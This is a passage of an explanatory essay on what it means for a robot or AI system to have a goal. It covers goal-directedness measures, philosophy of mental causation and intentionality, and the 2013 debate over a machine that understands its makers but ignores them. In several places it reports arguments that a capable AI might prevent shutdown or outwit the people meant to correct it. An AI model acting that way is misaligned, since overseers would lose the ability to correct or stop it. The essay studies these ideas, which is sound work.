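Rajcic and Søgaard begin with the difference between having a goal and being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the maze, all routes are equally good, and a mouse searching for cheese scores zero on the measure, just like one that wanders about. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect, and they warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence of its absence. That is a fair reply, but it means the measure can miss a goal completely. If we wall off cell 5, the five-cell robot still looks for a way there every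 time it plans, yet its score for reaching cell 5 is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a possible remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first test what a system is able to do and then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

Another problem is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or to secure the cheese for later. An experimenter can tell two such goals apart if she can set up a situation in which they call for different actions. For example, adding a sixth cell would distinguish "cell 5" from "the end of the row". But she can always think of a finer distinction she has not tested.

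At one extreme, a goal can be described in so much detail that it just restates the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness if the utility function may refer to the actions themselves. They therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it produces.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the smell of cheese, A may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. B's best move depends on which is true, and A's best move depends on what B will think. The causal models behind MEG assume that the rest of the world does not respond to the agent's reasoning in this way. Methods from game theory can represent such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially.

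They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the model someone chose for it, not a property of the system alone. They raise similar doubts about looking for goals inside neural networks. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, considers the dependence on a chosen model harmless because the measure's candidate goals are explicit. But it admits that a high score shows only that the behaviour is close to maximising some utility function, not that this function is the agent's own.

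The measures have some use on either position, as Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept. Once an observer has chosen the goals and the variables, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result. A score of 1.39 means that, by assuming the goal, she gave the robot's two moves four times the probability that guessing would have given them. If she had proposed that the robot's goal was to end up in cell 3, its two moves to the right would have produced a much lower score. The measures can therefore show that one proposed goal predicts the system's behaviour better than another in situations where someone has observed it.

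### Predictions about new situations

People usually ascribe a goal to a system to predict what it will do next, perhaps in circumstances nobody has seen yet. The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes this point in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One searches for its moves and the other looks them up in a table, and they play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then plays the new game perfectly, and the one with the table loses to almost anyone.

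Shah has objected that the intentional stance does not explain this difference. If being an agent just means that we can predict a system's behaviour by taking the stance, then our only evidence is past success, and we still need a reason to expect the predictions to hold in a new situation. This affects some arguments about the dangers of AI, in which a system is expected to do something it has never done before, such as preventing people from switching it off, because that would serve its goal. Shah thinks such arguments need further support, for example from how the system works, what its training tends to produce or observed trends.

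A good ascription should predict behaviour in new cases as well as old ones, but an observer cannot check this in advance by watching old cases. MEG has the same limitation, and on the ordinary row it gives the five-cell robot and the robot with a table the same score. MacDermott and colleagues expect that methods that look inside a system could cope better with such changes, though they consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

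Some newer tests vary the situation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates how stable a system's goal is when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect gets a low rating. Stability, like the resistance to reprogramming that Alexander asked for, is separate from whether a goal expression is operative.

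In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B could find its way to a goal square in a grid. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, though the prompt gave it no reason to, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. As with Goertzel's company, the goal that best predicts the behaviour differs somewhat from the stated one.

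Arghal and colleagues also used the network's internal activity to reconstruct an approximate map of where the model placed the walls, the goal and itself. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to this map. Someone who saw only the behaviour would have counted all of these moves as evidence that the model did not have the goal, although many may have been sensible attempts to reach it with a poor map. Some of them would be right on the map by chance, since there are only four directions. Simple edits to the internal activity did not reliably change what the model did, so it is not yet clear that the model was using this map.

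## If the hardware does all the work, does the goal expression cause anything?

An observer who only watches the five-cell robot cannot tell whether a written goal guides it. An engineer who measures its circuits can explain every movement, but her explanation doesn't need to mention a goal. When the robot leaves cell 3, a motor turns because current flows through it, and the current flows because voltages in the processor have switched on a transistor. She can trace these voltages back to the electric charges in the part of memory that holds the line (GOAL (AT ROBOT 5)). The charges affect the circuits through their size and position, so she doesn't have to mention that people read some of them as a 5.

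This suggests an argument that the goal expression causes nothing:

1. Every movement of the robot has a sufficient physical cause in its charges, voltages and motors.
2. An event that has a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two separate causes happen to coincide.
3. The goal expression, as an expression with a meaning, is not the same thing as the charges.
4. So the goal expression does not cause the movement.

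### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the best-known argument of this kind, about minds. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he asks how a desire can move a body if the physical world is *causally closed*, meaning that any physical event with a cause at some time has a physical cause at that time. Step 2 above is his *exclusion principle*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates the exception to it with a house that burns down because a lit match falls into the garbage just as lightning strikes. The goal line and its charges differ from the match and the lightning because the line can't be in memory unless something physical stores it.

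Kim also assumes *supervenience*, the claim that a creature's physical state completely determines its mental state. The robot has no mind to speak of, but its charges determine the contents of its memory in much the same way. Suppose the goal line causes the planner to adopt the plan RIGHT-RIGHT, which the memory also stores as charges. Kim argues that the only way to bring about a supervening property is to bring about its physical basis, just as the only way to change a picture's aesthetic qualities is to change the picture physically. The goal line would therefore have to cause the charges that store the plan. But the charges that store the goal line, together with the rest of the circuit, are already enough to cause them. Kim compares the apparent link between two mental events to the link between two successive shadows of a moving car.

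Kim took the argument to show that if desires cause anything, they cannot be distinct from physical states, so he rejected step 3 rather than conclude that desires cause nothing. His method is to define a property by its typical causes and effects, then look for the physical state that fits the definition. For the robot, having the goal line could mean being in a state that results from typing that line and that leads the planner to choose sequences ending in cell 5. In this robot, a certain pattern of charge fits that definition. The presence of the line is then just the presence of the pattern, and it causes whatever the pattern causes. Kim thought this method would probably work for beliefs and desires, but not for conscious sensations such as pain.

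Another robot might store the same line as magnetised spots on a disk, and its line would then have the effects of those spots. The drawback is that "having the goal line" would cover physical states with little in common, so Kim would not expect it to be a kind that science can state laws about.

### Causes at more than one level

If charges exclude the goal line as a cause, the same argument may exclude the charges. A voltage depends on where a great many electrons are, and physicists may find that particles they now consider elementary have parts. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, points out that nobody knows whether matter has a bottom level. If it has none, the exclusion argument seems to imply that nothing causes anything, since each level would be excluded by the one below it. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that his client need not pay damages, because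 it is an open question in physics whether cancer ever causes death. Block rejects the exclusion principle because this is clearly not an open question in physics.

He also doubts that causes compete for a fixed amount of work. If there are causal laws at several levels, a cause at each level can be sufficient without duplicating work. Kim had objected that if the mental cause were also sufficient, it would still produce its effect without the physical cause, and then a physical event would have no physical cause. Block replies with the example of Cain strangling Abel. If both men had eaten slightly different food for ten years, they would have consisted of different molecules, but Cain could still have strangled Abel, with other molecules doing the physical work. Likewise, if other electrons had stored the robot's goal line, they would still have sent the robot to cell 5.

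Kim regarded the exclusion principle as a general constraint and did not see how anyone could successfully challenge it. Morris (2022), in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?*, complains that Kim said too little about why physical causes should exclude others. Much depends on what a cause is. Kim said explicitly that a cause generates or produces its effect, a relation he considered in many ways stronger than the effect's merely depending on it.

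### Intervening on the goal line

According to the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. By this definition, the goal line causes the robot's behavior, since changing its 5 to a 1 before the robot plans sends the robot to the other end of the row. But one of the car's shadows doesn't cause the next, because if we shine a lamp on the road and remove one shadow, the next appears anyway. So on Woodward's account, Kim's comparison doesn't fit the robot.

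A defender of the exclusion argument can object that nobody has ever changed only the goal line. Every edit also changes the charges, and perhaps the new charges do everything. A drug trial that changed the patients' diet along with their medicine would be seriously flawed, because we would not know which had helped. The trial could have avoided this by keeping the diet the same. But no edit to the goal line can keep the charges the same, because they are what stores it. Woodward has replied to this kind of objection that an experimenter need not hold a factor fixed if the change being tested can't happen without changing that factor too.

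On his account, the line and the charges both cause the movement, and neither excludes the other. This is all an engineer needs to predict the effect of an edit, but someone who shares Kim's idea of production can accept all of it and still ask what produced the current in the motor.

### How detailed should the cause be?

Stephen Yablo holds that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it includes enough to bring about the effect and no unnecessary detail. In *Mental Causation* (1992), he describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but any other shade of red would have worked too, so its being red is the better candidate for the cause. Red and scarlet don't compete as causes, because being scarlet is one way of being red.

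The exact charges in the robot's memory are like the scarlet. Ordinary memory chips refresh their charges many times a second, and the 5 survives these changes. White explains in *The Elusive Low Level* that processors also copy data from main memory into a faster store called a cache, and keep frequently used values in even faster locations called registers. Programmers write the same instructions wherever the data is stored. The robot's planner may therefore read the 5 from different hardware at different times, but the robot still goes to cell 5. An explanation that mentions a particular pattern of charge in a particular chip includes details that the outcome doesn't require.

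Proportionality can also count against the goal line. Suppose we want the cause of the robot's first move, from cell 3 to cell 4. The robot would have made the same move if the goal line had contained a 4 instead of a 5, so the proportional cause is that the line specifies a cell to the right of cell 3. We need the exact number to explain why the robot stops in cell 5.

The comparison with colours is not perfect. Anything scarlet is red whatever surrounds it, but a pattern of charge counts as a 5 only because of how the rest of the machine uses it. The bits 00110101, for example, stand for the character "5" in the usual code for text and for the number 53 in binary. Critics can also say that proportionality only tells us which cause is worth mentioning, since the scarlet of that triangle presumably did act on the pigeon's eye.

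### Explaining without producing

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit agree with Kim that the production happens at the lower level, but they think the higher level still explains something. In *Program Explanation* (1990), they discuss a closed glass flask that cracks because the water in it is boiling. A molecule breaks the glass by happening to hit it hard enough in the right place, but the water's temperature makes it practically certain that some molecule will. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs for* the cracking, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things will happen while the machinery produces them.

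This applies almost literally to the five-cell robot. The goal line ensures that a suitable arrangement of charges is there to drive the motors when the planner needs it. If the owner replaces the memory chip and copies the line across, different charges will do the same job. Knowing about the goal line would give an engineer a reason to expect this that the history of the old charges alone would not.

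Woodward and Yablo would say the goal line causes the robot to go to cell 5. Jackson and Pettit would say the line is causally relevant and explains the movement, but doesn't produce it. Kim thought that, on Jackson and Pettit's view, higher-level properties have no causal power and only provide information about the processes beneath them.

These philosophers would all expect the robot to go to cell 1 if we wrote a 1, and to cell 5 if we moved the 5 to another chip. They disagree about whether such dependence is enough for causation, but they need not disagree about the result of any experiment. If dependence isn't enough, Block's problem returns for the charges, because they may only ensure that some suitable electrons are in the right places, and the same problem may arise at each lower level. We ordinarily say that charges cause currents, so to be consistent we should say that the goal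 line causes movements too, though not as an extra force alongside the charges.

### The shape of a symbol and its meaning

So far, "the goal line" has meant a pattern that the program can tell apart from other patterns, such as a 5 from a 1. We can call this pattern the symbol's shape, although it needn't look like a numeral. The meaning of the 5 is what it stands for, presumably the cell at the right-hand end of the row. Replacing the 5 with a 1 changes both the shape and the meaning, so the editing test can't show which one matters.

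Block borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a singer shrieks "Peace and quiet" and breaks a glass. The loudness and pitch of the sound break the glass, and the meaning of the words plays no part. The robot's planner likewise compares one pattern with another, and it would do so even if neither stood for anything. Rejecting the exclusion argument would not remove this problem, because the problem is about which property of the symbol causes the effect, not which level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* also separates exclusion from the problem of externalism, which arises because meaning seems to depend partly on things outside the thinker.

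### A robot wired backwards

Suppose a technician swaps the motor wires, so that the command RIGHT drives the robot left and LEFT drives it right. She also reverses the position sensor, which now reports 5 in cell 1, 4 in cell 2, and so on. She doesn't touch the program or the memory.

The robot starts in cell 3, the middle cell, so the sensor still reports 3. The planner chooses RIGHT-RIGHT as before, and the motors take the robot left to cell 1, where the sensor reports 5. The empty sequence passes the test, so the robot stays in cell 1 with (AT ROBOT 5) in its memory. If the program printed a message when it reached its goal, it would print one now.

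Reversing only one of the two has a different result:

| What the technician reverses | Where the robot ends up | Sensor reading there | Does the goal test pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cell 5 | 5 | Yes, and the robot stops |
| Motors only | Cell 1 | 1 | No, and it keeps pushing against the wall |
| Sensor only | Cell 5 | 1 | No, and it keeps pushing against the wall |
| Both | Cell 1 | 5 | Yes, and the robot stops |

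With only the sensor reversed, the robot reaches the cell its programmer wanted but keeps trying to get there. With both reversed, the computer goes through exactly the same steps as in the ordinary run, with the same readings and commands, and only the connections to the floor have changed.

The "5" may now mean at least three things. It may still mean cell 5, because that is what the programmer meant by it. In that case, the robot's record of its position is false, and the robot has failed without detecting it. Or "5" may now mean cell 1, because cell 1 produces that reading and is where the robot goes when someone writes a 5 in the goal line. Then the record is true, and the robot has succeeded. Or "5" may mean nothing beyond the reading itself, and the robot's goal has always been to get a 5 from its sensor.

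The third answer gives the ordinary robot and the rewired one the same goal, but it describes the planner badly, because the program has rules for moving between positions and none for changing readings in other ways, such as by tampering with the sensor. The other two answers differ over whether the robot is broken. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Saul Kripke argues that nobody can identify a malfunction from the machine alone. If a designer wanted the wires to melt or the gears to slip, a machine in which they do is working properly. Similarly, the wiring would be the same whether the technician made two mistakes or adapted the robot for an owner who numbers the cells from the right.

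If the meaning depends on the programmer's intentions, we can change it without touching the robot. She could decide tonight that "5" will stand for the left-hand cell, and tomorrow the robot would move as before. By Woodward's test, then, the meaning would not cause those movements. It would still help to explain why the line contains a 5, because she typed that digit believing it stood for the cell she wanted. If the meaning depends on the wiring, changing the meaning does change where the robot goes, but an engineer can describe the whole change in terms of wires.

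The goal expression is operative in both robots. Changing the 5 to a 2 sends the rewired robot to cell 4, and the program picks the moves that its world model predicts will satisfy the new line. An inspector who looked only at the memory and the program could tell that this line steers the robot, but she would need to examine the sensor and the motors to find out where the robot will go.

### Can a wall run the robot's program?

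All this assumes that the machine really is running the program. John Searle argued that observers assign computation to physical objects, which compute nothing in themselves. He claimed that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word processor. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. If they are right, it is no more a fact that the robot consults a goal line than that the wall does.

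A simple version of the argument uses the run from cell 3. A wall's temperature and vibrations keep changing, so its exact physical state is different every second. We can call its state in the first second "planning", in the next "moving from 3 to 4", then "moving from 4 to 5", and finally "stopped". With these labels, the wall has gone through the robot's run in the right order.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation has to get more than the actual sequence right. It must also support counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if the system had been in a different state. The robot's sensor can report any of five cells and its goal line can name any of five, which makes 25 combinations, and the hardware would have produced the appropriate plan for each. Our labels for the wall cover only one combination,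 so they give us no idea what the wall would have done in the other 24.

Chalmers concedes that this requirement is still too easy to meet for automata without inputs, because anything that contains a clock and a dial can satisfy their rules. He therefore considers automata whose states have several components, and requires a separate part of the physical system for each component. In the robot, one part of memory holds the position and another holds the goal, and an engineer can change either without changing the other. Someone could call a patch of plaster on a wall the goal line, but no change to the patch would make the rest of the wall "plan" a route to cell 1.

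Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period every open system implements the *trace* of a program, the series of states the program goes through in a particular run. Bishop asks whether running a program could be enough for having a mind, and it is reasonable to ask how states that never occurred could matter to that. But whether a goal line governs a robot depends partly on what would happen if the line were different, and a trace includes only what happened in one run.

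Searle accepted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought computation would still be relative to an observer. The robot example gives some support to this view. Suppose we read every number *n* in the ordinary robot's memory as 6 − *n*, and swap the names LEFT and RIGHT. The same circuits now implement a program whose goal line contains a 1 and which tries RIGHT before LEFT. This reading is also correct for all 25 combinations. The philosopher Oron Shagrir discusses such cases, in which one physical system implements several automata at once, as a difficulty for theories of implementation, including Chalmers's.

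The goal line contains a different digit under each reading, but both readings place that digit in the same part of memory and imply the same effect for each change to that part. An observer who prefers the second reading will say the robot's goal line contains a 1, but she will still find the robot at the right-hand wall.

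## Are a program's goals only its programmer's goals?

The programmer had a reason for typing the 5 in the robot's goal line, so one might conclude that the robot only carries out her goal and has none of its own. Scott Alexander similarly attributed the blue-minimizing robot's goal to the people who commissioned it.

The programmer caused the goal expression to be in the program, but it doesn't follow from this alone that its purpose belongs to her. An advertisement may cause a man to want a bag of crisps, but he is the one who wants the crisps, while the advertiser wants his money.

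### The charger moves

Suppose the programmer wrote 5 because the robot's charger, a metal plate in the floor, was in cell 5. Someone then moves the plate to cell 2 without changing the robot's memory. The robot still goes to cell 5. If it starts in cell 1, it drives over the charger on the way, stops in cell 5 and stays there until its battery runs down.

Someone who reads the memory will say the robot's goal is cell 5, because the goal line is still in effect. The programmer will say the robot is supposed to be at the charger. Someone who defines a part's purpose as what its maker put it there to do will agree with the programmer, and will add that the goal line no longer serves that purpose.

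An observer who ascribes goals from behaviour can say that the robot wants to be in cell 5, or that it wants to be at the charger and falsely believes the charger is still in cell 5. Both descriptions predict the same movements. But a person with that false belief would probably give it up after coming across the charger in cell 2. The robot has no sensor for chargers and nothing about them in its memory, so nothing could correct the supposed belief. Mentioning the charger therefore doesn't improve the observer's predictions.

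The programmer could have put more of her reasons into the program:

```
MEMORY
  (AT ROBOT 3)
  (AT CHARGER 5)
  (GOAL (SAME-CELL ROBOT CHARGER))
```

If someone changes the second line to (AT CHARGER 2), this robot goes to cell 2. Now it is useful to say that the robot had a false belief about the charger, because correcting the record changes where it goes. But the programmer wanted the robot at the charger only so that its battery would be full. If someone unplugs the charger, the robot will sit on it until the battery is empty. She could add a line about the battery, but she also has reasons for wanting a full battery, and at some point her reasons go beyond the program.

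People who say that a program's goal is really the programmer's usually mean that the line of code counts as a goal only because people gave it that role, not that it states exactly what she wants.

### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle distinguishes three ways of talking about thirst. A thirsty person really wants to drink. When we call a lawn thirsty, we are speaking figuratively. The French sentence "J'ai soif" really means that the speaker is thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. Searle says that the sentence has *derived intentionality*, which is meaning or purpose that a thing has only because its makers or users give it. The person's thirst has *intrinsic intentionality*. John Haugeland uses the term *original intentionality* for intentionality that doesn't come from anything else.

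On this view, the robot's goal line is like the French sentence. It is about cell 5 because people use it that way. If we say that the robot itself wants to be in cell 5, we are speaking figuratively, as we do about the lawn.

Dennett rejects the view that a program's goals are only its programmer's goals, but he explains why it is attractive. An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use. A computer that uses the encyclopedia to answer typed questions may seem to understand us, but it is still a tool. A chess computer has the goal of beating us and may even seem to conceal its plans, but it is hard to say why this should make it more than a tool.

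Even if the meaning of the goal line is derived, the outcome it states may not be anyone's goal. The stored characters "5" and "1" differ by a single bit, so a stray particle could turn the 5 in the goal line into a 1. The robot would then go to cell 1, though nobody wanted it there. Searle could reply that the 1 still stands for cell 1 because the programmer used digits to number the cells. That is a good reply, but it shows only that the notation came from the programmer, not that she wanted the robot to go to cell 1.

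A device's purpose can also come from someone other than its maker. Dennett's example is a coin detector from an American vending machine. It enters the same state when someone inserts a US quarter or a slug of the right weight and dimensions. It is a quarter detector that sometimes makes mistakes, rather than a detector of quarters and slugs, only because its makers and users want it to detect quarters.

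Dennett then imagines the detector, unchanged, in Panama, where a standard machine can't distinguish quarter-balboa coins minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. If a soft-drink company chose the detector to detect these coins, he says, its state means "quarter-balboa" from the first coin on, and US quarters now count as slugs. If the detector arrived by accident, its state means nothing there until someone decides to use it.

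The same can happen to the robot. After the charger has moved, a new owner might buy the robot to stand guard at a window in cell 5, and for her it works perfectly. If the robot's purpose depends on its users, it has stopped failing without any change to its program, and its purpose is no longer the programmer's.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

Most of Dennett's opponents would accept all this about coin detectors. But they think people are different, because there is a fact about what a person means or wants that doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes. Dennett replied in 1987 with a story about a much more capable machine.

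Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could build a fixed installation in a good location, but it couldn't move if someone decided to put a motorway there. So you build a giant robot with the capsule inside. It has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, since you will be unconscious. Other people may have the same idea, so it may also have to compete or ally with their robots.

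You give the robot one ultimate goal, to keep you alive, and it works out many others for itself. Some may take a century to pursue, and some may be unwise. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission for a different one.

Dennett argues that if the robot has only derived intentionality because you designed it to serve your ends, the same is true of us. He draws on the biologist Richard Dawkins's view that organisms are survival machines for their genes. Natural selection built us in ways that helped our genes survive, and we developed goals of our own, some of which do nothing for our genes. Dennett concludes that our intentionality is also derived, and that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, which represents nothing and has no foresight.

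A less elaborate robot could also do things its makers didn't foresee. In his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, objected to the saying that computers do only what their programmers tell them. The saying was a fair description of early programs that were lists of commands. But a programmer can also give a program methods to try without knowing which will work. Newell and Simon did this, and a 1956 program they wrote with Cliff Shaw found some fairly novel proofs in logic. Minsky thought the saying would make no sense at all for a program that chose its methods by remembering what had worked before, because the programmer would know so little about the situations it would meet.

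### Are people in the same position as the robot?

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled being astonished that philosophers ignored his suggestion or dismissed it as too radical, although the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But one can accept the biology and still doubt the comparison between the robot and us, because the sleeper built the robot to serve a purpose he already had in mind, whereas natural selection had nothing in mind. If "derived" means "received from someone who already had the purpose", only the robot's purpose is derived, not ours.

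Dennett was aware of this difference. He argued that we can still explain an organ's form by what it does well. Hearts exist because they pump blood, even though nobody planned that. He also thought that having a planner settles less than people suppose, because a maker's intentions don't determine what the thing will be good for. Someone may set out to make a pocket watch and end up with a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. This supports the conclusion that purposes are sometimes indeterminate, but it doesn't show that an organism gets its purposes from natural selection the way the robot gets its purpose from the sleeper.

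Searle denies the robot intrinsic intentionality because he thinks that running a program is not enough for a mind and that brains have causal powers a program lacks, not because somebody built the robot. He thinks an artificial machine with the same powers as a brain could have real desires. The story of the sleeper doesn't refute this, because either a designed machine or an evolved animal might have those powers or lack them.

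The story is more damaging to the argument that a machine's goals can't be its own because someone designed it to have them. If being designed for another's benefit were enough to rule out having goals of one's own, Dennett's opponents would have to explain why our origin in natural selection doesn't rule out ours. If they answer that natural selection isn't a designer with intentions, then whether a thing's goals are its own depends on who made it, even when the thing itself would be the same. The argument then wouldn't apply to an exact copy of the sleeper's robot that had come together by chance.

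The five-cell robot still isn't a plausible candidate for original intentionality, because it makes no long-term plans and can't be persuaded to change what it does. Dennett thought the choice of words for simple devices was a practical and rather boring matter.

### Why it moved and why it is built that way

Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps to separate the programmer's contribution from that of the goal line. When a room gets cold, a thermostat turns on the furnace. The *triggering cause* is the event that sets off the behaviour, here the drop in temperature. The *structuring cause* is whatever set up the system so that this event has this effect, for example an electrician connecting the thermostat to the furnace rather than to a doorbell.

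The triggering cause of a run might be someone switching the robot on in cell 3. The programmer's work is a structuring cause, because it explains why the robot goes to cell 5 when someone switches it on there. The goal line is part of the structure she created. Her wanting the robot at the charger and the goal line containing a 5 can both explain the movement, because her wish affected the robot through that line.

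Once a programmer has written a goal expression into a robot's program, the robot's behavior no longer depends on her wishes. Her purpose explains why the expression is there, but we need only the expression and the rest of the machine to predict what the robot will do.

Dretske did not think this gave the robot purposes of its own. He argued that an internal state has a meaning of its own only if it came to control behaviour through learning. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality this way but couldn't have it when it was first made. Suppose the robot explores the row, and its program writes into the goal line the number of the cell where the battery gauge rises. If the charger is in cell 2, the line will soon contain a 2 that nobody typed. The programmer wrote the learning rule, but the 2 is there because of what happened to the robot.

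Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp boundary between learning and using what one has learned. Suppose a faulty gauge rises in cell 4, and the program writes a 4. If the robot has finished learning, the 4 is an error, but if it is still learning, perhaps the line now stands for any cell in which the gauge rises, and there is no mistake. Any moment we pick for the end of learning seems arbitrary. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its meaning, natural selection should be able to give inborn states meaning over many generations. Dretske was willing to deny that there are inborn beliefs, which seems a serious drawback of his view.

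### What makes a program wrong?

The programmer would say that a robot sitting in cell 5 with a flat battery has gone wrong, although it followed its program exactly. In *Computational Intention*, the philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner (2020) explains how a program can be wrong. He starts with the definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. This definition is just mathematics and doesn't refer to any program. He then considers a short program that repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. Given 12 and 8, it divides 12 by 8, which leaves 4, then divides 8 by 4, which leaves 0, and outputs 4, as the definition requires.

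Suppose the program's output for some other pair of numbers doesn't match the definition. If someone has adopted the definition as a *specification*, the program is wrong and she should change it. But if she found the program on a piece of paper, tried it on a few numbers and guessed that it computes the greatest common divisor, the definition is her *theory* of the program, and the mismatch shows that her theory is wrong. In both cases, the test is whether every output is the greatest common divisor of the inputs. According to Turner, how a person uses the definition determines whether the program or the definition has to change when they don't match.

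"The robot stops at the charger" can also be either a programmer's specification or an observer's theory. Once the charger has moved, the robot is wrong according to the specification, whereas the theory is false and the observer should replace it with "the robot stops in cell 5". Neither the programmer nor the observer has made a mistake about how the robot behaves.

The programmer may also have written a narrower specification, "the robot stops in cell 5". Turner describes how developers often begin with a theory of what their clients need, revise it after interviews and focus groups, and then fix it as the standard for the program. The programmer's theory was that a robot in cell 5 would be at the charger. That was true when she fixed the specification but is false now. The robot still meets the specification, so she could test against it for years without finding the problem.

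The robot can't find the mistake either, because no step of its program compares the goal line with what the programmer wanted. Someone has to notice that the charger has moved and change the 5 in the goal line.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

A more capable robot might work out for itself that the programmer wanted it at the charger. Would it then go there? In 2013, several writers on AI argued about a similar question for a far more powerful machine, one programmed to make people happy. If it worked out that it could do this by keeping everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs, would it go ahead even though everyone objected?

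The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought such a machine was a contradiction, because if it misunderstood "make people happy" so badly, it would misunderstand much else and never become powerful enough to be dangerous. Alexander Kruel, a critic of warnings about AI risk, similarly argued that software developers and their customers select for products that understand what people mean and do it. A machine capable enough to understand its makers would therefore be developed from many earlier machines that did what their makers meant.

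Kruel illustrated this with a robot that attends university. It might kill a student who was blocking its way to class, which its makers would certainly consider a failure. But its makers also have to get it to take the stairs instead of jumping from the fourth floor, and Kruel saw no reason why it should be harder to get it not to strangle students. Makers who failed at one would probably fail at the other, and their robot would break itself before it became much of a threat.

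Rob Bensinger, who had started the discussion with a story about a disastrous wish, answered that the genie knows but doesn't care. A robot that jumps from the fourth floor has misunderstood something about falling, but a robot can kill a student without misunderstanding anything. Staying intact is useful for almost any goal, so a capable machine has a reason to correct mistakes that would damage it. Whether it has a reason to correct mistakes that harm students depends on its particular goals.

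Loosemore later said that people had misread his argument, which was that a machine that ignored such an obvious contradiction in one area would reason badly in others too. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a later contribution to the debate, explains why the other side saw no contradiction. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, the machine would listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted.

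Yudkowsky had set out the underlying idea in 2008, in *Ghosts in the Machine*, where he writes, "The program is the AI." People tend to imagine instead that a program gives instructions to a little ghost inside the computer, which reads them and decides whether to obey. He gives the example of a student whose program printed a total before calculating it. The student thought the computer should put the steps in the right order because that order was obvious, but nothing in the computer could recognize it.

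If a machine rejects its instructions, as people fear, or acts on what we meant by them, as people hope, something in its code and inputs has led it to do so. Programmers still don't have to decide everything in advance. Yudkowsky notes that the chess computer Deep Blue found better moves than its programmers could have, but it found them because of the code they had written.

A commenter on *Ghosts in the Machine* defended the student by pointing out that in some programming languages, the computer works out the order of the steps itself. This fits Yudkowsky's point, because somebody had to build those languages to do that.

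We can build a small version of the genie. Suppose the robot has a module that understands the programmer's emails and adds a correct line to its memory:

```
  (AT ROBOT 3)
  (GOAL (AT ROBOT 5))
  (PROGRAMMER-WANTS (AT ROBOT 2))
```

If the planner reads only the goal line, the robot goes to cell 5. The robot has the information that the programmer wants it in cell 2, but no step in the program uses this to choose a movement. If we add an instruction to copy what she wants into the goal line before each search, the robot goes to cell 2. The module that interprets her emails works equally well in both versions.

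Bensinger was therefore right that understanding an intention doesn't make a program act on it. But Kruel could reply that a competent programmer would add the copying instruction, or would soon notice that it was missing. His argument was about what developers are likely to build, which we can't learn from the two versions of the robot.

The copying instruction also depends on how the module decides what the programmer wants. If it goes by her last order, and that was "go to cell 5", the robot will end up in cell 5 again. Bensinger worried that the makers of a powerful AI would have to tell it what counts as their intention before it was clever enough to help them, and that they might get this slightly wrong. The five-cell robot's programmer would discover such a mistake as soon as the battery went flat. Yudkowsky warned that with a more capable system, a flawed design could seem to work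 well until the system was able to outwit the people meant to correct it.

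## Do trained neural networks store a goal in one place?

In all the programs described so far, a person wrote the code that chooses the actions. Even when the robot learned which number to put in its goal line, its programmer had written the planner that read the line. In a neural network, nobody writes the rules for choosing actions. A network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations on its inputs. Engineers arrange the operations, but a training program sets the numbers in them, called *weights*. A large network has billions of weights, and none of them are labeled, so if the trained network behaves as though it had a goal, we can't find that goal by looking for a line labeled GOAL.

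The program that trains a network usually does contain a goal expression, though. In *reinforcement learning*, this program lets the network act, scores the results with a *reward function* and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The programmer writes the reward function in ordinary code to state what she wants, but the network may never read it.

### What a reward does to the weights

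We can train a version of the five-cell robot that has no goal line, planner or table. It has only one weight *w* for each of the cells 1 to 4. In each cell, it moves RIGHT with probability

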